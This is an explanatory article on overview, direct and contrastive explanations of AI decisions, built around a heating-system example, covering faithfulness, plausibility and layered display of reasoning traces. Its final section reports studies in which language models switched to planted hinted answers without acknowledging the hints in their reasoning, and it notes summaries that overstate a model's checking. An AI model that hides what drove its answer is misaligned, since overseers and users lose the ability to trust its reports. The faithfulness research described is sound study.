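# Overview, direct and contrastive explanations of AI reasoning: how to write, test and choose between them

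## What the three kinds of explanation are

When an AI system diagnoses an illness, recommends a purchase or solves a physics problem, it can explain its conclusion with an overview, a direct explanation or a contrastive explanation. An overview briefly states the conclusion and only its one or two main reasons. A direct explanation gives all the relevant reasons or steps, without comparing the conclusion to a chosen alternative. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for reaching this conclusion rather than a particular alternative. The conclusion is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

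Suppose a household asks an assistant which of three heating systems to install. The assistant scores each system out of 10 on four criteria. Higher scores are better, so a 9 for purchase price means a low price and a 9 for emissions means low emissions. The assistant multiplies each score by its criterion's weight and adds up the results for each system.

| System | Running cost (weight 0.4) | Purchase price (0.3) | Emissions (0.2) | Noise (0.1) | Total |
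|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 8 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Pellet boiler | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Gas boiler | 4 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 5.5 |

The assistant recommends the heat pump. A one-sentence explanation in each mode could run like this:

- Overview: the heat pump is the best choice, mainly because it is cheap to run and low in emissions.
- Direct: the heat pump has the highest total, 6.4, which comes from running cost (3.2 points), emissions (1.8), purchase price (0.9) and noise (0.5).
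- Contrastive: the heat pump comes out ahead of the pellet boiler because its better scores for running cost and emissions outweigh its worse score for purchase price.

All of these are true of the same table. The foil in the contrastive sentence is the pellet boiler, so a household that had expected to buy a gas boiler would need a different sentence.

### The names that studies use

Researchers use different terms for these explanations. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) calls direct explanations "unilateral". Its example is a system that recommends treatment P because it addresses symptoms X, Y and Z, without mentioning other treatments that might address some of the same symptoms. The paper puts most existing decision aids in this group, along with LIME and SHAP, two widely used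 methods that estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. Other studies call direct explanations "full" or "complete". Those words can be slightly misleading, since a complete list of the heat pump's points still contains nothing about the pellet boiler.

Explanation Ontology's *Explanation Types*, a web catalogue of fifteen kinds of explanation, has two entries that fall under the direct mode. A "trace based" explanation gives the sequence of steps the system took to reach its result. A "rationale" explanation gives the reasons for a decision in terms lay people can follow. The difference between steps and reasons looks small in the heating example, where the steps of the sum are also the reasons for the choice, but it is much larger in other systems.

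The nearest label for an overview is "summary". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a "reasoning summary" that a language model had condensed from a much longer text. Readers can tell from that name where the text came from, but not how much it leaves out. A summary that touches briefly on every step is closer to a short direct explanation than to an overview.

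Contrastive explanations often appear as answers to "why not" questions, but such an answer can be only half of a contrastive explanation. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, the paper behind the web catalogue, give the example of a clinician who asks, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" Their system would answer that treatment guidelines favor Drug B and that Drug A is not sufficient for the patient's hyperglycemia (high blood sugar). The second reason answers "Why not Drug A?" but doesn't, on its own, give the clinician a reason to choose B.

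These papers use "fact" and "foil" differently. Chari and colleagues apply the words to pieces of evidence, so the patient's hyperglycemia is the foil. Buçinca and colleagues follow the philosopher Peter Lipton, who applies them to outcomes. In that usage, the foil would be Drug A.

A counterfactual explanation can look contrastive, but it describes how a change in the input would change the output. For example, if the heat pump's score for purchase price were 2 instead of 3, its total would drop to 6.1 and the pellet boiler would win. This describes a hypothetical heat pump, whereas a contrastive explanation compares the two options as they are. Buçinca and colleagues complain that people often confuse the two kinds of explanation, but acknowledge that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs, since any change of output then leads to the one alternative.

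A dual explanation gives arguments both for and against a single answer. Palod and colleagues describe theirs as a contrastive method, and it does contrast merits with demerits, but it need not name a foil. A dual explanation of the heating advice could set low running costs against a high purchase price without mentioning another system. Results about dual explanations are therefore not results about explanations of why the AI gave one answer rather than another.

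### Expert systems that printed their rules

Attempts to make programs explain themselves began about fifty years ago with expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge, often as if–then rules. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), the aim of the systems of the 1970s and 1980s was largely to put a program's internal goals and strategies into words.

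The best-known of these programs was MYCIN, which advised physicians on infectious diseases. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the MYCIN group, Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP, a programming language. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify to a physician whatever question the program had just asked. Randy Davis later turned RULE into a WHY command and added a second command, HOW.

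*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session with these commands. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the user types WHY. MYCIN then prints the rule that needs the answer. The organism already meets the rule's conditions on staining, shape and oxygen use. If the infection also did not begin in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's certainty scale) that the organism belongs to the family enterobacteriaceae. If the user types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one goal and prints the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. HOW goes the other way, from a premise down to the rule that established it or to the answer the user typed earlier. MYCIN could do this because it kept a "history tree", a record of every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried, and whether each rule had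 succeeded.

Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) reviewed the first fifteen years of this work and sorted the explanations into three categories. His example is a car maintenance program that diagnoses a clogged fuel filter as the cause of a dead engine.

- A reasoning trace explanation cites the rule: the user reported a spluttering engine, and the program has a rule that connects this symptom to the filter.
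- A strategic explanation describes the plan of the search: of three engine subsystems, the program checked the fuel system first because the symptoms pointed there.
- A deep explanation gives the mechanism: a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, and so the engine fails.

All of Southwick's categories are direct explanations, because none of the example sentences contrasts the filter with another possible fault. The categories differ in the kind of reason they give.

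The other modes appear in his review, mostly as responses to complaints. Users found long rule traces too detailed, so the designer of a system called BLAH let them cut off the tree of reasoning at a chosen depth, which yields something like an overview. Southwick also reports that the standard HOW and WHY commands covered at most three of the more than a dozen question categories in one scheme. "Why didn't X happen?" and "Which is better, X or Y?" were among those without a satisfactory answer. MYCIN went somewhat further. Scott and colleagues show that its separate question-answering module accepted questions such as why it had ruled out streptococcus, and answered them by looking for what had prevented the relevant rules from applying. This gave a why-not answer about a single organism, while the "critiquing" systems of the 1980s came closer to full contrast. In one of them, ATTENDING,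 an anaesthetist entered a plan for a patient, and the program compared it point by point with possible alternatives.

### Showing that an answer is right and reporting how the system reached it

An explanation may be meant to justify a conclusion, by giving good reasons to believe it, or to report the process, by describing what the system actually did to reach it. One text may not do both, though people often expect it to. The early expert systems illustrate this.

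Swartout (1981) worked on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. His paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, describes two established ways to make such a program explain itself. A programmer could write the explanations in advance and attach them to parts of the code. But if someone later changed the code without updating the text, the explanations would no longer match what the program did. Alternatively, the program could translate its code, and the record of what the code had done, into English, which guaranteed that the explanations matched its behaviour.

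For a patient with high calcium in the blood, the translated text showed that the program set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. It could not provide the medical reason for lowering the dose, which is that high calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its pace. The programmers had known this, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why baking powder is in the recipe. Similarly, one of MYCIN's rules forbids tetracycline for children under seven but doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth. Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, in which an automatic programmer built the advice program from medical facts and principles and recorded each decision. The program could then look up the justification for a step in that record.

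So the translated explanations were accurate reports but poor justifications. Language models have roughly the opposite problem. They write fluent reasons for almost any answer, but it is an open question whether those reasons had anything to do with how the model reached the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) states that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer.

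A reasoning trace is the text that a language model generates before its answer, and many people read it as a record of the model's reasoning. A post-hoc explanation is text that the model generates after the answer, to justify it. Palod and colleagues say that researchers have tended to treat traces as "provenance explanations", accounts of where the answer came from. They consider this a mistake, and a fair amount of experimental evidence now supports their view. They add that users of the leading commercial models seldom see a trace, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead.

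The phrase "reasoning trace" has changed its meaning since Southwick's review. MYCIN's trace was a log of the rules that had produced the conclusion, so a reader could rely on it as a report. A language model's trace is more output from the same model, and researchers have to find out by experiment how closely it matches the computation behind the answer.

The heating example shows that either claim can be true without the other. If the assistant is a language model, it might favour the heat pump only because the household happened to list it first, and then write out the weighted sum. The sum is correct and is a good justification for buying a heat pump, but it is a false report of what the model did. If the assistant does calculate the totals but misreads the gas boiler's score for running cost as 9 instead of 4, the gas boiler's total rises to 7.5 and the assistant recommends it. An explanation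 that includes the 9 then accurately reports a bad reason, and it is also the explanation most likely to help the household find the mistake.

An overview, a direct explanation or a contrastive explanation can each be a justification, a report, or an attempt at both.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the conclusion, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction. It found that many papers conflated the two or never said which they were measuring.

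A wrong answer can have a faithful explanation, as in the example of the misread gas boiler, or a plausible one. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may well be worse off than with no explanation.

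It follows from the definitions that nobody can assess an explanation's faithfulness by reading it. Anyone who needs the explanation doesn't already know how the model works, so they can only judge how sensible it sounds. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that supposedly highlights the words it relied on, but highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was made up.

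Researchers instead change the input. In an erasure test, they delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the model's output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests suit language models. A model may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing sentiment has been removed, it may change its answer over a missing comma, and it may give different answers to the same input on different runs. If the output stays the same without the supposedly decisive words, that is still some evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues allow. A changed output is harder to interpret, because the damage to the text may have caused the change.

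Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is always simpler than the process it describes, so it loses some information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strict test of "faithful or not" would fail practically every method. They ask researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. For example, the overview sentence about cheap running and low emissions fails the strict test because it leaves out the heat pump's poor score for purchase price. It does fairly well on a graded scale because it names the two criteria that contribute 5.0 of the 6.4 points.

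Developers have an incentive to work on plausibility first, since users notice it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for user-friendly interfaces may be making explanations more convincing but less faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that people who make decisions with a language model should treat its explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how it reasoned. In the same paper, they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. These positions are hard to reconcile, and which one applies probably depends on what the user can check. The household can redo the sum for the heat pump with a calculator, and if the scores and weights are right, the recommendation holds however the assistant arrived at it. But a consumer organisation that wants to know whether the assistant will treat the next thousand households the same way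 needs to know what actually drives the recommendations.

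## Writing an overview and linking it to the detail

The writer of an overview, whether a person or a program, first has to choose the one or two reasons to keep. The next steps are to state the conclusion with those reasons, say what was left out and link to the detail. The heating assistant's overview was "the heat pump is the best choice, mainly because it is cheap to run and low in emissions". It doesn't say what was left out or link to the detail, and only the word "mainly" suggests that there are other reasons.

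### Choosing which reasons to keep

People make the same kind of choice whenever they explain something to each other. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy to find out how they do it. It mentions a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long but contains over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the accident. People explaining the accident pick just a few of them.

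If a question has a foil, people look for what differs between the fact and the foil. Miller imagines a program that has labelled one picture a fly and another a beetle. The number of legs can't explain the different labels, because both creatures have six, but the number of eyes can. An overview names no foil, and when a question has none, Miller suggests reading "Why P?" as "Why P rather than the normal case?"

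People also prefer abnormal causes. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but there is oxygen at every launch. Faulty seals are rare, so they make a better explanation, even though the role of the oxygen is more certain. People prefer intentional causes too. In an experiment that Miller describes, participants rated explanations of an accident on an icy road. In different versions, someone had sprayed the road deliberately, someone had put water there by accident, or the water came from a storm. They rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst.

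Two more criteria concern how closely the outcome depends on a cause. A cause is necessary if the outcome would not have happened without it, and robust if it would still have produced the outcome under somewhat different conditions. Miller links necessity to responsibility, citing Chockler and Halpern's formula 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this cause alone. Suppose three doctors vote 2–1 for surgery. Each doctor in the majority is fully responsible, because changing that doctor's vote would reverse the decision. If the vote is 3–0, one colleague would have to switch before another doctor's vote could decide the outcome, so N is 1 and each doctor's responsibility is 1/2.

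Whether a reason is worth giving also depends on the listener. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers say what they have grounds to believe, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant and speak clearly. Miller reports an experiment that fits this account. Participants read a police file on George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to someone else. If they thought the listener already knew about George's character, they talked about the circumstances of the fight, and if they thought the listener already knew the circumstances, they talked about his character.

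Irrelevant information can mislead listeners, because they assume the speaker had a purpose in mentioning it. In another experiment, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Those who also read irrelevant facts about the student made less extreme predictions in both cases. This "dilution effect" disappeared when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random.

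Applied to the heating advice, these criteria pick out the following points.

| Criterion | What it picks out |
|---|---|
| Difference from the foil | Against the pellet boiler, noise drops out, since both systems score 5. |
| Abnormality | The winner has the worst purchase price of the three. |
| Intention | Someone chose to give running cost the largest weight. |
| Necessity | If the heat pump had only matched the pellet boiler on running cost, or only on emissions, it would have scored 6.0 and lost. |
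| Robustness | Running cost and emissions stop being enough if purchase price gets slightly more weight. |
| Relevance to the listener | A household that already knows heat pumps are cheap to run needs to hear something else. |

The entry on necessity supports both of the assistant's reasons, since the heat pump needed each of them to win. But the entries on abnormality, intention and robustness add facts the assistant left out, and two of these count against its advice or at least weaken it. Miller also stresses that people are biased in how they select causes. His criteria describe which explanations people give and like, so a writer can satisfy them and still leave out something the reader needs for a good decision.

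### Why simple explanations are easy to believe

Miller lists simplicity, in the sense of citing fewer causes, among the qualities people value in an explanation. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) measured this preference by asking students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one symptom each. When participants weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

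That may have been sensible, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one. In her second experiment, Lombrozo therefore gave 144 participants the number of cases of each disease, so they could work out which explanation was more probable. Fewer people chose the single disease as it became less probable, but over a third chose it even when the pair was ten times as likely.

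Lombrozo fitted a statistical model to these choices. It suggests that participants gave the numbers roughly the right weight but initially believed the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one. When the pair was twice as likely as the single disease, about two-thirds of participants chose the single disease, as if it were twice as likely as the pair. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause, because most participants (69%) could do the relevant calculation when Lombrozo set it as a maths problem, and those who could were not significantly more likely to choose the pair.

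The preference also affected people's estimates of how common the diseases were. In the third experiment, 108 participants watched a series of aliens being tested for each disease and later made these estimates. About 7% of the aliens had the disease that explained both symptoms. In the condition where the pair of diseases was twice as likely, participants who had chosen the simple explanation estimated 19% on average, compared with 8% among those who had chosen the pair.

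In the last experiment, Lombrozo told some participants how many aliens had both diseases, so they didn't have to calculate it. Only 17% of them chose the simple explanation, a single disease, compared with 61% of participants in the second experiment who faced similar odds without that number. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much weaker effect, and 46% still chose the single disease. This is a reason for an overview to state a close result outright. Many households won't work out the heat pump's 0.2-point lead from the full table, even though they could.

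These experiments apply only partly to overviews. Lombrozo compared rival explanations that cited different numbers of causes, whereas an overview and a direct explanation describe the same decision. The preference for simpler explanations also varies with what needs explaining. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when one or two causes explained two independent effects, as with Treda's symptoms. It was modest when the causes explained a single effect, and it reversed under a third arrangement. A recommendation is a single effect with several contributing reasons, so the preference is probably weaker there than in Lombrozo's results.

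Readers may also fail to notice that an overview is incomplete. *How people detect incomplete explanations* proposes that people turn an explanation into mental models of causes and effects, and consider it complete if it all fits in a single model. The theory predicts that they will rate a chain, in which A causes B and B causes C, as more complete than an explanation in which A causes both B and C. *New theory on explanatory completeness*, a note by one of the researchers behind the theory, mentions five studies that support its predictions. If the theory is right, readers judge completeness by how well the stated parts fit together, so a tidy overview could feel complete however much it omits.

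### What users learn from incomplete explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, studied the effect of leaving things out of an explanation. Borrowing two terms from logic, they called an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. Mentioning only some of the system's reasons makes an explanation less complete, while replacing the system's actual method with a simpler one makes it less sound.

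The researchers gave 17 people without a computing background a playlist from a music recommender. The program first found artists through listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs by those artists. Each participant had one of four versions of a paper explanation of this process. After each song, a researcher asked why the program had recommended it. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements each participant made about the program from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score out of 10.

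| Version | Why this song | Other information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Sample of the actual decision trees | 15 similar listeners, the program's certainty, a flow chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores, and mostly high trust |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | One simplified tree | 10 similar listeners, the program's certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
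| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the actual decision trees | 5 similar listeners | Scores among the worst, and explanations seemed costly to use |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature, such as loudness | Same as in the first version | Second-best average score, but the three lowest trust ratings |

Kulesza and colleagues expected the medium version to do best and the fullest version to overload people. Their results suggest the opposite, although each group had only four or five members and the researchers describe the study as qualitative.

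When participants didn't know how the program worked, they guessed. Every one of them assumed at some point that it used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though every version included a full list of the song features available to the program. One participant had read the list several times before asking whether the computer had access to the lyrics.

Participants were also poor at telling what kind of fault an explanation had. On 21-point scales, their ratings of soundness and completeness differed by an average of only 1.5 points. People given the sound but incomplete version correctly rated it as slightly more sound than complete, but people given the complete but unsound version did the same. So a writer can't rely on readers to work out what an overview lacks.

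Even the least complete of the four versions included several pages of decision trees, so none was an overview in the ordinary sense. The single-feature sheet was closest to a typical one-line explanation. Kulesza and colleagues compare it to a film recommender whose explanations mention only genre, and they class it as unsound because it presents a simpler rule than the one the program used.

A small change of wording can have the same effect in an overview. "Mainly because it is cheap to run and low in emissions" is sound but incomplete. Without "mainly", it suggests that the assistant looked at only two criteria. A household that reconstructed the decision from those two would get 5.0 points for the heat pump and 4.2 for the pellet boiler, a lead four times as large as the real one.

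Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and that designers who need to make explanations less demanding should cut soundness first. This is doubtful advice for an overview, given how little participants trusted the unsound version. Later work by the same group, which Miller cites, summarised the lessons as three principles: be sound, be complete and don't overwhelm. Miller notes that the first two conflict with the third. An overview can avoid much of this conflict if it is sound and links to a complete account.

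### A better overview of the heating advice

"Lowest running costs and emissions" is a true description of the heat pump, but it leaves out three things. The heat pump scores only 3 out of 10 for purchase price, it beats the pellet boiler by only 0.2 points, and the result changes if the weights for running cost (0.4) and purchase price (0.3) are swapped.

| System | Total with original weights | Total with the two weights swapped |
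|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Pellet boiler | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Gas boiler | 5.5 | 6.0 |

After the swap, the recommended system comes last. Even a somewhat smaller change would move it out of first place. For every 0.1 of weight that moves from running cost to purchase price, the heat pump loses 0.5 points and the pellet boiler only 0.2, so their scores are equal once about 0.07 has moved. A household might easily change its weights by more than that within a few hours.

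The assistant's original overview has 18 words. Here is another with 18:

> The heat pump wins narrowly: it is cheapest to run and lowest in emissions, but dearest to buy.

This version keeps the conclusion and both reasons. It makes room for the margin and the main drawback by dropping "the best choice" and "mainly because". It doesn't mention noise, which can't affect the choice between the two leading systems and might only dilute the rest. Nor does it mention the weights, because there isn't space to explain what a weight is. The link to the detail can do that job if its label describes what the household will find:

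- "What if purchase price matters more to you?" opens the totals for all three systems and lets the household change the weights.
- "All scores and weights" opens the full table, with the source of each score.

A label such as "Learn more" would be shorter, but the household couldn't tell from it that the advice depends on a preference nobody had asked about.

How much the overview should include depends on whether the omitted facts could change the decision. If the heat pump had scored 3 points higher under any plausible weights, the original sentence would have been fine. Here, a household short of cash might well choose differently if it knew the price, so the price has to be in the overview, which everyone reads.

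### Opening the detail on request

Designers call this arrangement layering or progressive disclosure. The overview comes first, and users open further levels if they want them. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) applied it in *RETRACE* to the reasoning traces of language models, which can run to thousands of words. Before building the system, they showed prototypes to four experts, who all read the summaries first and then opened only the parts that interested them.

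ReTrace sends a trace from DeepSeek-R1 to a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which divides it into phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. The second model also writes a one-sentence summary of each phase and of each smaller step within it. One view shows the phases as blocks that fill the screen, and the other shows them as a timeline. In both, clicking a phase opens the summaries of its steps, and clicking a step opens the original text.

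Felder and colleagues tested the two views against the raw trace with 18 participants, 11 of whom came from computer science or engineering. Each participant used all three formats, with a different problem for each: an arithmetic word problem, a reading comprehension question and a logic puzzle. The researchers varied the order and which problem went with which format. They asked participants to summarise the model's strategy, find particular points in its reasoning and judge its answer.

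| Measure | Raw trace | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries (median, 0–2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3* | 0.3 |
| Participants who found where the model became confident (of 18) | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task (median, 1–7) | 4 | 5 | 6* |
| Workload (median, 0–100, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5* | 15.0 |
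| Participants who judged the answer correctly (of 18) | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Confidence in that judgment (median, 1–5) | 5 | 5 | 4 |

An asterisk marks a difference from the raw trace that Felder and colleagues report as statistically significant. The clearest benefits are in how the task felt to participants. The blocks reduced workload, and the timeline made the task seem easier. All but one participant preferred a structured view to the raw trace, but participants were not significantly faster with the structured views.

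The evidence on comprehension is weaker than it looks. The largest difference was in estimating how much of the trace was checking, and it arose because both structured views displayed the answer. Participants also wrote better summaries of the model's strategy, but they could see the second model's summaries while writing. They did worse with the timeline than with the raw trace at finding the point where the model became confident, a task that required closer reading.

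Most participants said that understanding the model's process made them more confident, but some felt more doubtful after seeing how often it hesitated and rechecked its work. The problems were easy to check, so nearly everyone judged the answers correctly in every format. The experiment therefore can't show whether layering helps people catch wrong answers. It also had no condition with summaries alone, so the benefit of being able to open the original text is unknown.

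An example from Felder and colleagues shows why that access matters. DeepSeek-R1 works out that Betty, who has $95 towards a $100 wallet, needs $5 more, then spends several lines checking. According to the second model's summary, DeepSeek-R1 "rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods", including an algebraic approach. In the original text, it mostly repeats the same addition, and the algebra is that addition with an M for the missing amount. Someone who read only the summary might think the answer had passed several independent checks. Felder and colleagues acknowledge that the second model can misinterpret a trace, which is why ReTrace links every summary to the original lines. They also do not claim that the trace is a faithful account of how the reasoning model computed its answer.

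### How often people open the detail

There is little evidence on this, and it comes from people who had a reason to look. Felder and colleagues report how long participants took, but not how often they opened the original text. Kulesza and colleagues counted how often participants looked at some of the sheets they were given. Participants used the sheet about the current song during almost every song. They looked at the flow chart of the whole process much less often, on average 1.4 times if their song sheet showed a single feature and 0.8 times if it showed the full decision trees. Participants with the more demanding sheet seem to have had less attention left for anything else.

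They would probably have benefited from the flow chart. When participants referred to it, half described the recommendation process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest offering such general information as a layer that users can open from the explanation of a particular case. But participants in their study already had the flow chart within reach and seldom picked it up.

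Ordinary users will probably open the detail less often than these participants, who had a researcher next to them asking questions. Kulesza and colleagues cite Bunt and colleagues, who found that users had very little interest in any explanation when they had no direct control over a system's reasoning. Miller expects people to need fewer explanations as they get used to a system, and warns that attaching one to every decision may distract them. This is a good argument for keeping the detail closed by default, but it also means that users will often read only the overview.

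### Summaries without a trace behind them

In many commercial products, users can't open the original reasoning trace. Palod and colleagues noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary instead. Felder and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 because it was one of the few reasoning models that revealed its complete trace.

The summary a user sees of an OpenAI model's reasoning depends on the model and the developer's settings as well as on the trace. A reply to JD42 in the OpenAI developer forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* quotes the company's guide to reasoning models, which says that a "summarizer" produces the text and that the available kinds differ between models. One model supports a "concise" summarizer and another a "detailed" one, while the setting "auto" selects the most detailed kind available. Two summaries may therefore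 differ in detail because of the product's settings, and a user has no obvious way of knowing this.

Sometimes there is no summary either. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in a reply in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, another thread on the forum, developers receive summaries only if they ask for them. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a contributor who appears to work for OpenAI says that two older models, o3 and o3-pro, sometimes left out the summary even when the developer had asked for it, particularly if the request allowed the model to use tools. In such a product, readers can't tell from a missing summary how much reasoning took place.

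Users may also mistake other text for a summary. The current version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* advises developers who want a faster first response to have the model write a short preamble before it continues with deeper reasoning. This preamble can't summarise reasoning that the model hasn't yet done, though it may look like an overview.

A summary of this kind is an overview without the detail beneath it. The user can't see which steps the summarizer dropped, whether it made the checking sound more thorough than it was, or whether the model considered and rejected another answer. A developer who builds on such a model can still link the overview to other kinds of detail. The heating assistant could show its scores, its weights and the sources of both, and the household could check the recommendation against them without seeing the trace.

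## Writing a direct, step-by-step explanation

In the heating example, the household gets a direct explanation by opening the link labelled "All scores and weights", which leads to a table showing every multiplication and total.

| System | Running cost | Purchase price | Emissions | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 6.4 |
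| Pellet boiler | 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | 7 × 0.2 = 1.4 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Gas boiler | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 | 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 5.5 |

A shorter version could list only the heat pump's four contributions. The household could check that they add up to 6.4, but would need the other eight contributions to check that 6.4 is the highest total. The full table covers all three systems but still counts as a direct explanation, because it doesn't single one out as the foil.

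The table also shows which scores matter most, because changing a score by one point changes the total by that criterion's weight. If the heat pump scored one point lower for running cost, it would fall behind the pellet boiler. One point lower for emissions would produce a tie, and one point lower for noise would leave it in front. So the household knows to question the running cost score first, which it couldn't learn from an overview, even one that mentions the narrow margin. Anyone who has paid a large gas bill would also notice a misread score, such as a 9 for the gas boiler's running cost.

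The step-by-step explanation takes longer to read than the overview. Its table contains 31 entries (12 scores, 4 weights, 12 contributions and 3 totals), while the 18-word overview contains no numbers. A full check takes 12 multiplications and 9 additions. An expandable display like the ones for reasoning traces can postpone that work, but a household that wants to check the result still has to do it.

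### Where the steps came from

The same table could reach the household's screen in three ways, and it would look identical each time.

An ordinary program might calculate the totals, pick the highest and print a log of what it did, much as MYCIN printed its rules. From the log, the household can tell that these numbers produced the recommendation and that a different score would change the totals, but not whether the scores are right or the weights sensible.

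A language model might write out the multiplications as a reasoning trace before it names the heat pump. The household can then infer that this text was part of the model's input when it generated the answer. Finding out whether the text affected the answer requires an experiment.

The model might instead name the heat pump first and produce the table when the household asks why. The table is then an argument made after the choice. It shows that the heat pump has the highest total if the scores and weights are correct, but not how the model chose it.

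Some systems combine these. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into program code before solving it, so the calculation is faithful by construction. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace.) For the heating advice, the model would write the weighted sum as code and a computer would run it. The household would get a genuine log of the arithmetic, but would still have to check that the model had put the right scores into the code. The method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can express as a program.

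### Testing traces with planted hints

Researchers can test whether a model's trace mentions what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. According to Young, they found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned these cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. They added six kinds of hint to questions from the standard tests MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases where the hint had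 changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young extended this work to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times when given one of the five hints that consisted of added text. Young then measured in two ways how often the traces acknowledged the hint.

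| Hint | Acknowledged, according to a language model acting as judge | Acknowledged, according to a keyword search, with three other judges for unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
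| Someone obtained this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The methods disagree because they measure different things. A keyword search counts any mention of the professor, whereas the judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changes which model ranks highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models by the keyword method but seventh according to the judge. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), therefore advises against comparing rates from studies that used different classifiers. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Young's judge and 39% in the earlier study, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria were broader, so the difference doesn't show that traces have become more faithful.

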